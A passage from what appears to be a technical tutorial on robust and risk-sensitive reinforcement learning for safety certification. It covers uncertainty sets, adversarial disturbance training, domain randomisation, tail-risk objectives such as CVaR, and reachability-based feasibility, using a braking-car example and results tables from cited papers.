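Replacing the average over actions with a maximum gives the equation for the best policy. Without a horizon, a discount γ multiplies the second term and V no longer depends on t. Applying the equation repeatedly still converges, because each pass multiplies the error by at most γ.

Rectangularity is the assumption that the adversary can choose separately. Wang, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions*, distinguish two versions. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, the adversary chooses independently for each state-action pair, so 𝒫 is the product of one set per pair. Under s-rectangularity, it makes one choice per state, which fixes the transitions for every action in that state. They also show that for a set with flat sides, such as one defined by an interval for each probability,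 only finitely many corner points matter.

The inner minimum is sometimes simple. In the set Wang and Zou use, the next state at each step follows the nominal transitions with probability 1 − R, and the adversary chooses it with probability R. The minimum is then (1 − R) times the nominal expectation plus R times the lowest value of any state. For the robot on the ledge, the worst state is a fall, so the worst case is the same as if it slipped with probability R at every step.

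Li, Lan and Zhao prove that, under (s, a)-rectangularity, some single table in 𝒫 gives the policy an ordinary value equal to its robust value. An engineer can therefore write down the worst case and simulate it. However, the table need not correspond to any physical configuration, because the result only guarantees that it belongs to the rectangular set.

### One configuration per episode or a new one at every step

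A two-step task shows what rectangularity can change. The first step succeeds with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, and the task succeeds if both do. The configuration is p, which lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A drone flying out and back in a steady wind is similar, since a wind that helps on one leg hinders on the other.

If p is fixed for the episode, the probability of success is p(1 − p). It is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and lowest at either end of the range, where it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A rectangular adversary can choose p separately for each step. If it chooses p = 0.3 for step one and p = 0.7 for step two, each step succeeds with probability 0.3, so the worst-case probability of success is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

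The lower figure is a valid lower bound for the fixed configuration. Under rectangularity the adversary can still use the same p twice, so it only gains options, and a minimum over more options cannot be higher. The bound is enough to certify a success probability of at least 0.05, but not one of at least 0.2, even though the policy meets that requirement for every fixed p. The ratio between the two worst cases grows with the length of the task. For three such pairs of steps in a row, the fixed worst case is 0.21³ ≈ 0.0093 and the rectangular one is 0.09³ ≈ 0.0007.

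The gap is zero when the same value is worst at every step. Low deceleration lengthens the stop at every point during braking, so an adversary that could change the road at every moment would always choose a = 2, and the car would need the same 100 m. The step-by-step worst case is pessimistic only when a value that is bad in one state is good in another.

The right adversary depends on the physical system. A fixed adversary suits a payload's mass, and a changing one suits gusts. If p can change between the two steps, 0.09 is the correct worst case and 0.21 is an unsafe overestimate. Wang and Zou let their adversary use a different table at every step, while Li, Lan and Zhao define theirs as choosing once. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, both definitions lead to the same Bellman equation and therefore the same value, so the calculation does not distinguish a fixed configuration from a changing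 one, even when the difference matters in reality.

A policy with memory can also learn about a configuration that stays fixed. Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, study policies that face one of a finite list of known environments without being told which. They give the example of a medical treatment that must work for two populations of patients when no test can tell them apart beforehand, but which can adapt to how the patient responds. In another example, the policy repeats an action until the outcomes show which environment is likely, then makes the choice that suits it. It can reach its goal with a probability as close to 1 as desired in both environments, but never exactly 1. The memory needed grows as 1/η², where η is the smallest difference between the environments' transition probabilities. If an adversary instead chose the environment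 afresh at every step, the policy could not use past outcomes to predict the next one, so Raskin and Sankur call guarantees based on independent choices overly pessimistic.

Randomising can raise the worst-case probability of success. Suppose that action A succeeds only in the first environment and action B only in the second, and that the policy has one attempt. Either action alone has a worst-case probability of 0, while choosing between them by a coin toss gives 0.5. Randomising does not raise the lowest margin, because the coin can select the action that fails in either environment.

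### The cost of an exact answer

If ω is fixed and Ω is a short list, a given policy is easy to evaluate by computing its value in each configuration and taking the lowest. Finding the best policy is much harder. Raskin and Sankur prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy reaches a required probability of success in both of two known environments. This holds for memoryless policies, which use only the current state, and for policies with memory, even when the environments contain no loops apart from states that lead back to themselves. In a single known environment, the best policy can be found in polynomial time.

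For tasks with a finite horizon, earlier work had shown that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the policy may use its whole history, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) prove that if the policy may use only the current state and the time, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The complexity class of that decision problem lies between NP and PSPACE. Polynomials appear because the probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities, and the same probabilities must satisfy one inequality for each environment.

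When Ω is continuous and its parameters link several states, even a fixed policy's worst-case value can be hard to compute. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) explains that no Bellman equation holds for such sets in general, and that computing this value is strongly NP-hard even if the set is a convex polyhedron. Standard value iteration still runs, but it solves the problem for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the original, so it returns only a bound. If the polyhedral set is rectangular, an optimal policy can be found in polynomial time.

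Li, Kuhn and Sutter offer three alternatives. The first algorithm moves randomly through the set of environments, with a bias towards those where the policy does badly. It finds the true worst case but is slow. The second is deterministic and faster, but has an error that grows with how far the set is from rectangular. The third combines policy evaluation with policy improvement. It comes within ε of the best worst-case value after a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε⁴, so making the error ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many iterations.

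For certification, the direction of the error matters more than its size. If a search stops before reaching the worst environment, the value it returns is too high and can support a certificate only if a proved limit on the error is subtracted. The rectangular bound is never above the true worst-case value, so it needs no correction, which is a strong reason to use it despite its pessimism.

### Safety values against an adversary

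The robust Bellman equation above adds up rewards, and a sum can hide a single violation. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, use a safety value function that records the worst moment instead. Let h(x) be the margin of state x, so that the state is safe when h(x) ≥ 0. The safety value of a trajectory is the lowest h along it, which is the signed margin of □(h ≥ 0). The safety value of a policy is the lowest such number that an adversary can force. For the best policy it satisfies

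V(x) = min { h(x), max over u of min over a of V(x′) },

where u is the policy's action, a is the adversary's disturbance and x′ is the state that follows from both.

States with V(x) ≥ 0 form the robust invariant set. From any of them, some policy can stay safe forever, whatever the adversary does. In the braking example, if the adversary can set the deceleration anywhere between 2 and 8 m/s² at every moment, a car at speed v needs up to v²/4 metres to stop, so its gap to the obstacle must exceed that distance. At 20 m/s and 60 m from the obstacle, the car has not yet crashed, but it is outside the set because the adversary can make it crash. At 15 m/s and the same distance, it is inside the set because it needs at most 56.25 m to stop.

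"Dual robustness" means that the policy should withstand both disturbances aimed at its safety and disturbances aimed at its reward. The method alternates between a safety policy and a task policy. The safety policy maximises the safety value, which identifies the invariant set. Inside this set, the task policy maximises the worst-case return using only actions that keep the system there. Outside it, the task policy copies the safety policy to limit the violation. Li, Hu and colleagues prove that the procedure converges when states and actions are finite and the dynamics are deterministic. Their practical version, dually robust actor-critic (DRAC), uses neural networks instead of tables and trains one adversary for each type of disturbance.

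DRAC was tested on a cart with a pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker, with five random seeds each. The pole had to stay within 0.2 radians of vertical, the car between two boundaries, and the walker's torso within limits on height and angle. The adversary could push the cart with up to half the force available to the policy, and on the racing car it had a quarter of the policy's range. Only DRAC and a simplified version without the reward adversary stayed safe without an adversary, against the safety adversary and against the reward adversary. Two safe-learning methods that assume no disturbances stayed safe only without an adversary. An earlier adversarial method with a bonus for staying safe violated the limits heavily even without an adversary.

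These results show that training against safety attacks helps, but they do not certify safety. DRAC's own trained adversaries produced the attacks, and a stronger adversary might find failures that they missed. The training formula can also overstate safety. It estimates the safety value as (1 − γ_h)h(x) + γ_h min{h(x), V(x′)}, with γ_h slightly below 1. With γ_h = 0.9, a state whose margin is 10 now but will certainly fall to −1 at the next step gets a value of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = +0.1, so it appears safe.

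### Adversarial training and changed physical parameters

The idea of training against an adversary predates deep learning. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) traces it to H∞-type control methods, which treat control as a game against disturbances. These methods give strong guarantees but become intractable for systems with more than a few dimensions. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL). One network controls the robot, a second applies disturbing forces, and each trains against the other. The method scales to complex robots, but training is unstable because the adversary can learn faster than the policy and overwhelm it.

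Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, found that a simulated walker trained in this way spends much of its time fallen or nearly motionless, where it learns little. Their method, RACER, penalises the adversary for attacking when the robot is already close to falling. It also discourages disagreement between the two networks that estimate the policy's value. After training, they froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it. The mean returns over five seeds, with standard deviations, were:

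| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498 ± 1 | 498 ± 1 | 499 ± 0.3 |

RACER builds on QARL, an earlier method that strengthens the adversary gradually. RACER has the highest mean on every task, but its lead is small compared with the variation between seeds, especially on Hopper-Stand. The new adversary finds a damaging disturbance but not necessarily the worst one, so the true worst-case returns may be lower than those reported. Wu and colleagues tested changes in mass and friction separately, but they summarised each sweep by its average return, which can be high even for a policy that fails at one corner of the range.

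Other recent experiments vary the physical parameters. *Taming the Adversary* reports that training against forces also made policies more robust to errors in mass, most clearly for an inverted double pendulum, even though mass was fixed in training. This is plausible because an error in mass acts much like an extra force, but that force grows with acceleration and may exceed the training limit. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changed mass, friction and gravity after training. Its method outperformed M2TD3, an algorithm that trains directly on the max-min problem over a fixed set, in most of the environments tested. Training on a worst-case objective evidently does not guarantee the best performance under changed dynamics, since the training only approximates that objective.

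Training without an adversary can also remove a particular weakness. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a safety filter takes over when the learned policy needs correcting. A pendulum policy trained at the nominal mass needed the filter about 30% of the time (standard deviation about 25 percentage points) when the mass was 0.7 times nominal. After training with masses drawn at random between 0.6 and 1.4 times nominal, it needed the filter 0% of the time. For a cart with a pole, filter use fell from 13.91% to 0.16%. For a quadrotor that was already robust, the random masses made almost no difference. A result at 0.7 times the nominal mass is only one point of the robustness value function, so a claim about the worst case would need results across the whole range.

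### Learning the configuration set from data

Every worst-case value depends on Ω, so the choice of Ω needs evidence. A common choice is a ball around the nominal transition probabilities, which contains every transition table within a chosen distance of them. This is convenient because the ball can be made rectangular, but the radius has no direct physical meaning. An engineer who knows that friction may fall by 20% cannot determine the right radius from that number alone.

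Learning a policy for such a set also takes a lot of data. In the first of their two papers, Ghosh and colleagues study a learner that can interact only with the nominal environment, where states that matter in the worst case may hardly ever occur. For one standard distance, they show that the number of samples needed grows with the fifth power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon requires 32 times as many samples. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) extends the approach to large state spaces and assumes that no environment in the set allows a transition that is impossible in the nominal one. Without this assumption, the data needed can grow exponentially. But like Chatterjee's assumption, it leaves out unforeseen failures.

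Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, start from a model whose transition probabilities are known formulas in a few unknown parameters, and use data to rule out values of those parameters. The two-step task shows how this works. Suppose that repeated trials give a confidence interval of 0.3 to 0.7 for the success of step one, and 0.2 to 0.6 for step two. The first interval limits p directly. The second limits 1 − p, so p must lie between 0.4 and 0.8. Both hold only if p is between 0.4 and 0.7. The same data then support three different bounds:

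| What the adversary may choose | Worst-case probability of success |
|---|---|
| Each step's probability, from its own interval | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| A separate p for each step, between 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| One p for both steps, between 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |

If each of the two intervals misses the true probability at most 2.5% of the time, both are correct at least 95% of the time, so the plausible set contains the true p at least that often. In general, Schnitzer and colleagues divide the permitted error δ among all the unknown formulas, so the true configuration lies in the plausible set with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, every policy's worst-case value over the set is a lower bound on that policy's true value. This holds even for a policy chosen with the same data, because whether the set contains the true configuration does not depend on the policy.

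Computing an exact worst case over the plausible set is NP-hard in general, so they enlarge the set to a rectangular one, which keeps the bound valid. They compared several versions on six benchmark problems, each with 100,000 simulated trajectories and a confidence level of 99.9%. In the smallest version of a Mars rover problem, with about 192,000 states, they could show with separate intervals only that the best policy's probability of success lay between 0 and 0.797. Tightening each interval with the shared parameters narrowed the range to 0.488–0.515 using the same data, and the computation took 115 seconds instead of 92. A still tighter rectangular set exceeded the two-hour limit on this problem, but on a small aircraft problem it raised the lower bound from 0.719 to 0.725 and took 47 seconds instead of 6.

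The plausible set can also be empty. If the data put each step's success probability between 0.3 and 0.4, then p must be at most 0.4 because step one succeeds with probability p, and at least 0.6 because step two succeeds with probability 1 − p. No value of p satisfies both constraints, and treating the two intervals separately would not reveal this. If the model is correct, an empty set occurs with probability at most δ, so finding one is evidence that the formulas p and 1 − p are wrong.

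The guarantee covers only the configuration that produced the data. If an engineer collects all the trajectories on one afternoon with one payload, more data will shrink the plausible set around that afternoon's ω. The bound can be very tight, but it may not hold in the next day's wind.

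## Averages, tails and the risk of falling short

A worst-case value does not depend on how often each configuration occurs. To use that information, an engineer puts a probability distribution on Ω and treats the configuration of the next episode as a random draw from it. J(θ, ω) is then random, even if the policy is fixed and nothing within an episode is random. For the braking car, suppose that 70% of roads are dry, 25% wet and 5% icy. The policy that brakes at 60 m has a margin of +35 m on dry roads, +10 m on wet roads and −40 m on icy roads.

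### Four summaries of one distribution

The average value is the expectation of J(θ, ω) over the distribution:

0.70 × 35 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.05 × (−40) = +25 m.

The same car overshoots the obstacle on every icy road. Since the average stopping distance is 35 m, any policy that brakes more than 35 m from the obstacle has a positive average margin. A policy that brakes at 40 m has an average margin of 5 m but fails on wet and icy roads, which make up 30% of episodes. A positive average margin therefore does not certify that a policy is safe in any particular configuration.

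We can infer a little more from an average probability of success, because no probability can exceed 1. If the average is 0.99, configurations with a success probability below 0.9 can make up at most 10% of the distribution, because a larger share would by itself raise the average failure rate above 0.01. But we cannot tell from the average which configurations these are. The car that brakes at 60 m has an average success probability of 0.95, but its success probability on ice is 0.

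The violation risk is the probability that J falls below a required level c:

r(θ, c) = P(J(θ, ω) < c).

With c = 0, the risk is 5% for this car. Schnitzer and colleagues, who define risk this way, point out that a higher guaranteed level comes with a higher risk. If the car has to stop at least 20 m short of the obstacle, the risk rises to 30%.

The quantile, also known as value at risk (VaR), is the highest level that the policy reaches with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the accepted risk. At α = 5% it is +10 m, because exactly 95% of roads give a margin of 10 m or more. At 4% it drops to −40 m. Petrik (2023) objects in the lecture slides *Safe RL* that the quantile ignores everything beyond its cut-off. If the icy road became so slippery that the car overshot by 140 m, the 5% quantile would still be +10 m and the violation risk would still be 5%.

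The tail value, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average of J over the worst fraction α of the distribution. The worst 5% consists of ice alone, which gives −40 m. The worst 10% is half ice and half wet road, which gives −15 m. The worst 30% takes in all the ice and all the wet road:

(0.05 × (−40) + 0.25 × 10) / 0.30 ≈ +1.7 m.

| Worst fraction α | Quantile (m) | Tail value (m) |
|---|---|---|
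| 5% | +10 | −40 |
| 10% | +10 | −15 |
| 25% | +10 | 0 |
| 30% | +35 | +1.7 |
| 50% | +35 | +15 |

At α = 100%, the tail value equals the average, +25 m. As α shrinks, it falls to the worst case. It is never above the quantile or the average, but the quantile can be higher or lower than the average.

Whether a policy passes a test based on a tail value depends on the chosen fraction. This policy fails if the value must be non-negative for the worst 10%, but passes if it must be non-negative for the worst 30%. Engineers therefore have to fix the fraction before the test.

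If the tail value at α is at least 0, the quantile is too, so the violation risk is at most α. This makes the tail value a cautious substitute for the quantile, which is harder to optimise. The resulting bound can be well above the true risk. For this car, the bound is 25% and the true risk is 5%. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) instead trains policies under a direct limit on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold.

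Petrik warns of an error in computing tail values. The common shortcut is to average every outcome at or below the quantile, which is wrong when a few outcomes carry most of the probability. For the worst 10% it would average all the wet and icy roads and return +1.7 m. The correct formula is

CVaR_α = the highest value over z of z − E[max(z − J, 0)] / α.

Here z = 10 gives the highest value. The expected shortfall below 10 m is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 m, so that value is 10 − 2.5/0.10 = −15 m. In this case, a failing policy would pass if the shortcut were used.

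The violation risk also depends on whether the distribution is over configurations or episodes. Suppose again that the brakes engage one second late in 10% of episodes. The expected margin is negative only on ice, so the violation risk computed from expected margins is still 5%. But the car also hits the obstacle in 10% of wet episodes, so the probability of a collision is 7.5%.

### Domain randomisation

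Training for the average value is simple. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a configuration and holds it fixed. The training algorithm then adjusts θ to increase the return, and over many episodes this raises the average across the distribution. This method is called domain randomisation. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states its objective as an average return over a family of MDPs.

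*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) traces the history of domain randomisation. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector entirely on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. A year later, Peng and colleagues trained a robot in simulation with randomised mass, friction, damping and delay, and it could push objects on real hardware without further tuning. Randomisation alone was not enough in other work from 2018, where a policy for a four-legged robot transferred successfully only after its designers had also improved the simulated model of the robot's motors.

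The width of the training distribution also matters. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compares training without randomisation to training with four increasing widths of randomisation, testing each policy in 15 fixed environments. When the test environments were centred on the nominal one, narrow randomisation often improved on training without randomisation, but widening it further could reduce the gain. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the real machine as accurately as practical and then randomising only what remains uncertain.

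The choice of objective can decide which policy comes out of training. Take the earlier scoring rule, 100 points minus the final gap if the car stops short and −50 if it does not:

| Braking distance (m) | Dry | Wet | Ice | Average | Worst 30% | Worst 10% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 99 | −50 | −50 | 54 | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| 51 | 74 | 99 | −50 | 74 | 53 | 12 | −50 |
| 101 | 24 | 49 | 99 | 34 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

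Training on the average favours braking at 51 m, which fails on every icy road. A tail objective at 30% favours the same policy. At 10%, it favours braking at 101 m, the only one of the three policies that is safe on all roads. The switch happens at about 12%, but this number depends on the scoring rule and is not a meaningful safety threshold.

### Training on the tail

EPOpt, a method from 2017, already maximised a tail value over a collection of simulators. He and Xu judge that such caution helps when the target environment is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but needlessly reduces performance otherwise.

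*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to adapt to a new configuration from its recent experience there. The goal is to maximise the average return over the worst fraction α of configurations. The paper's simplest algorithm, CVaR-ML, runs the policy in a batch of random configurations and trains only on the worst fraction α.

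In tail training, the tail usually consists of trajectories, and changing the policy changes how likely each one is. This biases the standard gradient estimate, which uses a learned value function to reduce noise, and the estimate can even point in the wrong direction. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the bias disappears when the tail consists of configurations, because the probability of a configuration, such as an icy road, does not depend on the policy.

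CVaR-ML still wastes data, because with α = 5% it discards 95% of its episodes. The paper's second algorithm, RoML, instead repeatedly shifts the sampling distribution towards the configurations where the policy currently does worst, and uses weights to keep track of where the tail of the original distribution begins.

In a simulated maze with a slippery bridge, where configurations differed in the amount of rain, ordinary training produced a policy that took the short route over the bridge and occasionally fell off. Both tail methods, RoML and CVaR-ML, learned to take the longer, safer route. On a harder task, a running robot with varying body mass, the mean return over the worst 5% of configurations was 1,072 with ordinary training, 1,259 with RoML and only 38 with CVaR-ML. RoML improved tail returns in all 18 experiments on simulated robots and average returns in five. It requires a known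 distribution of configurations and control over which ones appear in training.

More recent experiments confirm that a tail objective does not always produce a better tail. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, compare average training with DRM, a tail objective that draws on Greenberg and colleagues' work, and with two methods that predict which configurations will be hardest and train on them. The older of these, MPTS, predicts difficulty for the policy as it was before the latest update. The new one, ICRPM, predicts it for the updated policy. Mean returns over ten runs, with standard errors, were:

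| Method | Lunar lander, worst 50% | Lunar lander, worst 10% | Robot arm, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 243.0 ± 14.2 | 185.5 ± 30.4 | 70.1 ± 1.4 |
| DRM | 184.2 ± 25.0 | 96.8 ± 36.6 | 72.9 ± 1.0 |
| MPTS | 268.5 ± 3.4 | 251.8 ± 4.1 | 75.7 ± 1.1 |
| ICRPM | 285.3 ± 2.6 | 265.8 ± 2.1 | 78.3 ± 0.7 |

On the lunar lander, whose engine strength varied, optimizing the tail directly gave much worse tail performance than optimizing the average. On the arm, it gave slightly better tail performance. ICRPM had the best results in all three columns, although DRM beat it on the worst 10% of another reaching task.

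The ranking of methods can also change with the fraction of worst cases considered. For a cheetah-like robot with varying target speeds, a method labelled OHTM did worse than training for the average on the worst 50% (−160.0 against −153.6) but better on the worst 10% (−194.8 against −209.9). A single tail value is therefore a weak basis for comparing methods. *Fast and Robust* (2025), an earlier comparison with seven random seeds, reports results for the worst 10%, 30% and 50%.

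All these numbers are returns, so they do not give the share of configurations in which the lander crashed.

### Safety constraints under uncertain models

Adding a separate limit on cost brings these methods closer to a safety specification. The obvious limit, a budget for the average cost over the randomised simulators, has the same weakness as an average margin. If two road surfaces are equally common and the policy's costs on them are 0 and 15, the average of 7.5 meets a budget of 10, but the policy exceeds that budget on half of all roads.

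Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the average over models with a risk measure such as the tail value. Their method, RAMU, applies the measure to both reward and cost. It works as follows:

1. The policy acts in a single training environment and records each move from a state s to a next state s′.
2. For each recorded move, the algorithm creates five alternatives by stretching or shrinking the change from s to s′ by up to 20% in each dimension.
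3. It estimates the future cost of each alternative and sorts the five estimates from worst to best.
4. It takes a weighted average that favours the worst. With the setting used in the experiments, the weights are about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06.
5. It does the same for reward, where the worst estimate is the lowest, and updates the policy to increase this cautious reward estimate while keeping the cautious cost estimate within the budget.

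Queeney and Benosman prove that the method's objective is equivalent to a worst case over a set of probability distributions, although the method never has to search for a worst environment. In the braking example, the tail value for the worst 10% is the lowest average margin under any distribution that makes no road more than ten times as likely as before. The worst such distribution raises ice from 5% to 50% and makes the other 50% wet road, giving an average margin of 0.5 × (−40) + 0.5 × 10 = −15 m.

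RAMU was tested on five simulated tasks, each with a cart and pole, a two-legged walker or a four-legged robot. The tests varied the pole's length from 0.75 to 1.25 (nominal 1), the walker's torso length from 0.1 to 0.5 (nominal 0.3) and the four-legged robot's torso density from 500 to 1,500 (nominal 1,000). A policy passed if it broke the safety limit on no more than 100 of 1,000 steps on average.

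| Training method | Tests passed | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, risk-averse | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU, plain average over models | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomisation, tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, other parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Training against an adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Reward and cost are measured relative to standard safe training. Most of RAMU's improvement came from considering varied models, and risk aversion added six percentage points. Domain randomisation helped much less when it varied a different parameter from the one changed in the test, such as the pole's mass instead of its length. RAMU did well without information about which parameter would change, but it still failed a fifth of the tests, even though the criterion allows violations on a tenth of all steps.

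RAMU also treats the model at each step as a separate draw, which does not match a configuration that stays fixed. In the earlier two-step task, the steps succeed with probabilities p and 1 − p. If p is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7 and stays fixed, the policy succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in either case, so the average and the worst-half value are both 0.21. Drawing p afresh at each step gives an average of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and taking the worst half at each step gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Separate draws can therefore make an average too optimistic and a tail value too pessimistic. Petrik likewise criticises step-by-step risk measures as poor approximations of the risk of a whole episode.

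*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods on two real machines, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. Policies trained with domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both machines. The paper's own method adds a penalty to the cost where randomised simulators predict different next states, which steers the policy away from situations that the simulators may predict badly. Its policies met the limit on both machines and completed every Go1 trial without a fall. RAMU, with its default settings, followed the commands in only 12% of its Go1 trials (± 4.8 percentage points) and fell in the rest, though tuning might have improved that result.

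As and colleagues also prove that their method satisfies the constraint in the real environment if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulators' errors. That effect is unknown without data from the real machine, so the method estimates it from how much the simulators disagree. If all the simulators have the same error, they agree and the penalty is too small.

### Rare configurations and unknown probabilities

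Critics of worst-case objectives argue that one very rare configuration can determine the whole result. If one road in a million has a = 1 m/s², the worst-case margin of the car that brakes at 60 m falls from −40 to −140 m, and a policy that is safe on all roads has to brake more than 200 m away. The average margin changes by less than a millimetre. Schnitzer and colleagues call worst-case assumptions over all parameter values potentially too conservative for this reason, and Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, warn that they can lead to poor average performance. Greenberg and colleagues add that some bad outcomes are unavoidable, as in certain medical treatments, and that maximising the minimum may then not help in choosing a policy.

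These are strong objections to the worst case as a training objective, but weaker ones to its use in a safety claim. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) notes that safety or regulation may require good performance even in environments that carry little weight in the average. Small risks also accumulate. If the car has a 5% risk of a violation on each drive, and the roads are independent, it has a 64% chance of at least one violation in 20 drives. The risk may also be uneven, since a driver in the mountains can meet ice every morning for weeks. A fleet-wide average would hide that driver's risk.

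A different weakness of the distributional approach is that the distribution is often unknown, as Petrik notes. Queeney and Benosman acknowledge that their guarantees depend on a distribution chosen by the user. Small errors in that distribution can change whether a policy passes. If 5% of roads are icy and 25% wet, the worst-10% margin of the car that brakes at 60 m is −15 m. If only 1% are icy, with the same share of wet roads, it is +5 m and the policy passes. If 15% are icy, it is −40 m, even though the average margin is still +17.5 m. Engineers can sometimes sample from the true distribution without being able to write it down, and those samples are enough to bound the violation risk.

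The two approaches work best together for a safety claim. An engineer can prove that a policy is safe in every configuration of a smaller set and then bound the probability of leaving that set. The car that brakes at 60 m is safe on all dry and wet roads, so its violation risk is at most the probability of ice, which is 5%. The engineer does not have to estimate how the other 95% divides between dry and wet roads. The argument also identifies ice as the condition in which the car should not drive.

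## Configurations in which no policy is safe

A policy can fail in a configuration because it is a poor policy or because no policy could have succeeded there, and the worst-case value does not distinguish the two. For example, if the braking car still approaches at 20 m/s but its sensor detects the obstacle only within 80 m, every policy brakes at some distance d of at most 80 m.

### The best achievable value

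For a configuration ω, the best achievable value is

V*(ω) = max J(θ, ω) over all policies θ.

Let J be the lowest margin of any trajectory. A configuration is feasible if V*(ω) is at least 0, or above 0 for a strict requirement such as gap > 0. For the car, V*(a) = 80 − 200/a metres:

| Deceleration a (m/s²) | Margin when braking at 60 m | Best achievable margin (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (dry) | +35 | +55 |
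| 4 (wet) | +10 | +30 |
| 3 | −6.7 | +13.3 |
| 2.5 | −20 | 0 |
| 2 (ice) | −40 | −20 |

At a = 3, the failure is due to the policy, since braking at 70 m would be enough. No policy is safe in any configuration with a at or below 2.5, so no amount of training helps on ice.

Feasibility depends on which policies are allowed. If the policy could also choose its approach speed, a car at 15 m/s would need only 56.25 m to stop on ice, and ice would be feasible. Infeasibility is therefore a reason to change the machine or its operating rules, for example by fitting a longer-range sensor or lowering the speed limit.

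### A safety value function that includes the configuration

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, computes the best achievable margin from every starting state. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), the safety value V(s) is the highest level that some policy can keep the margin h from ever falling below. V(s) satisfies the same equation as the safety value against an adversary, with the adversary left out.

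To cover a family of environments, append ω to the state and let the dynamics f leave it unchanged:

V(s, ω) = min { h(s, ω), max over u of V(f(s, u, ω), ω) },

where u is the action. V*(ω) is then the value of V at the starting state that belongs to ω.

For the car, h is the gap and V = gap − v²/(2a). We can check the equation over one second on the wet road. At a gap of 60 m and a speed of 20 m/s, V is 60 − 50 = 10. Full braking reduces the gap to 42 m and the speed to 16 m/s, so V is 42 − 32 = 10. Driving on at the same speed reduces the gap to 40 m, so V is 40 − 50 = −10. The better action gives 10, and the smaller of that and h = 60 is 10, which equals V at the start.

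Some papers reverse the sign. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a function h that is positive in unsafe states. Its value is the lowest peak of h that a policy can achieve, and a configuration is feasible when this value is at most 0. The paper also uses θ for the configuration. Multiplying its value by −1 gives the convention used here, so +20 on ice becomes −20.

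Classical solvers store V on a grid. With 100 grid points per dimension, each component of ω makes the grid 100 times larger. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) replaces the grid with a neural network that takes ω as an extra input, so a machine can look up the value for current conditions while it runs. But the network only approximates V, so a positive output does not prove that a state is safe. Even the exact V shows only that some policy is safe, which is no evidence about a particular θ.

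### How one infeasible configuration spoils the worst case

Suppose Ω contains the dry, wet and icy roads, and J is 1 for a policy that stops in time and 0 for one that does not. With the 80 m sensor, every policy has a worst-case value of 0 because none can stop in time on ice. The policy that brakes at 20 m and crashes on all three roads therefore ties with the one that brakes at 80 m and crashes only on ice.

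The margin breaks the tie, because the worst case is −20 m for braking at 80 m and −80 m for braking at 20 m. But this ranking depends only on the results on ice, where no policy is safe. It is sensible here only because earlier braking helps on every road. Suppose the car could also steer into a barrier, which counts as a margin of −5 m on any road. Steering into the barrier would have the best worst case, although it fails on two roads where braking is safe.

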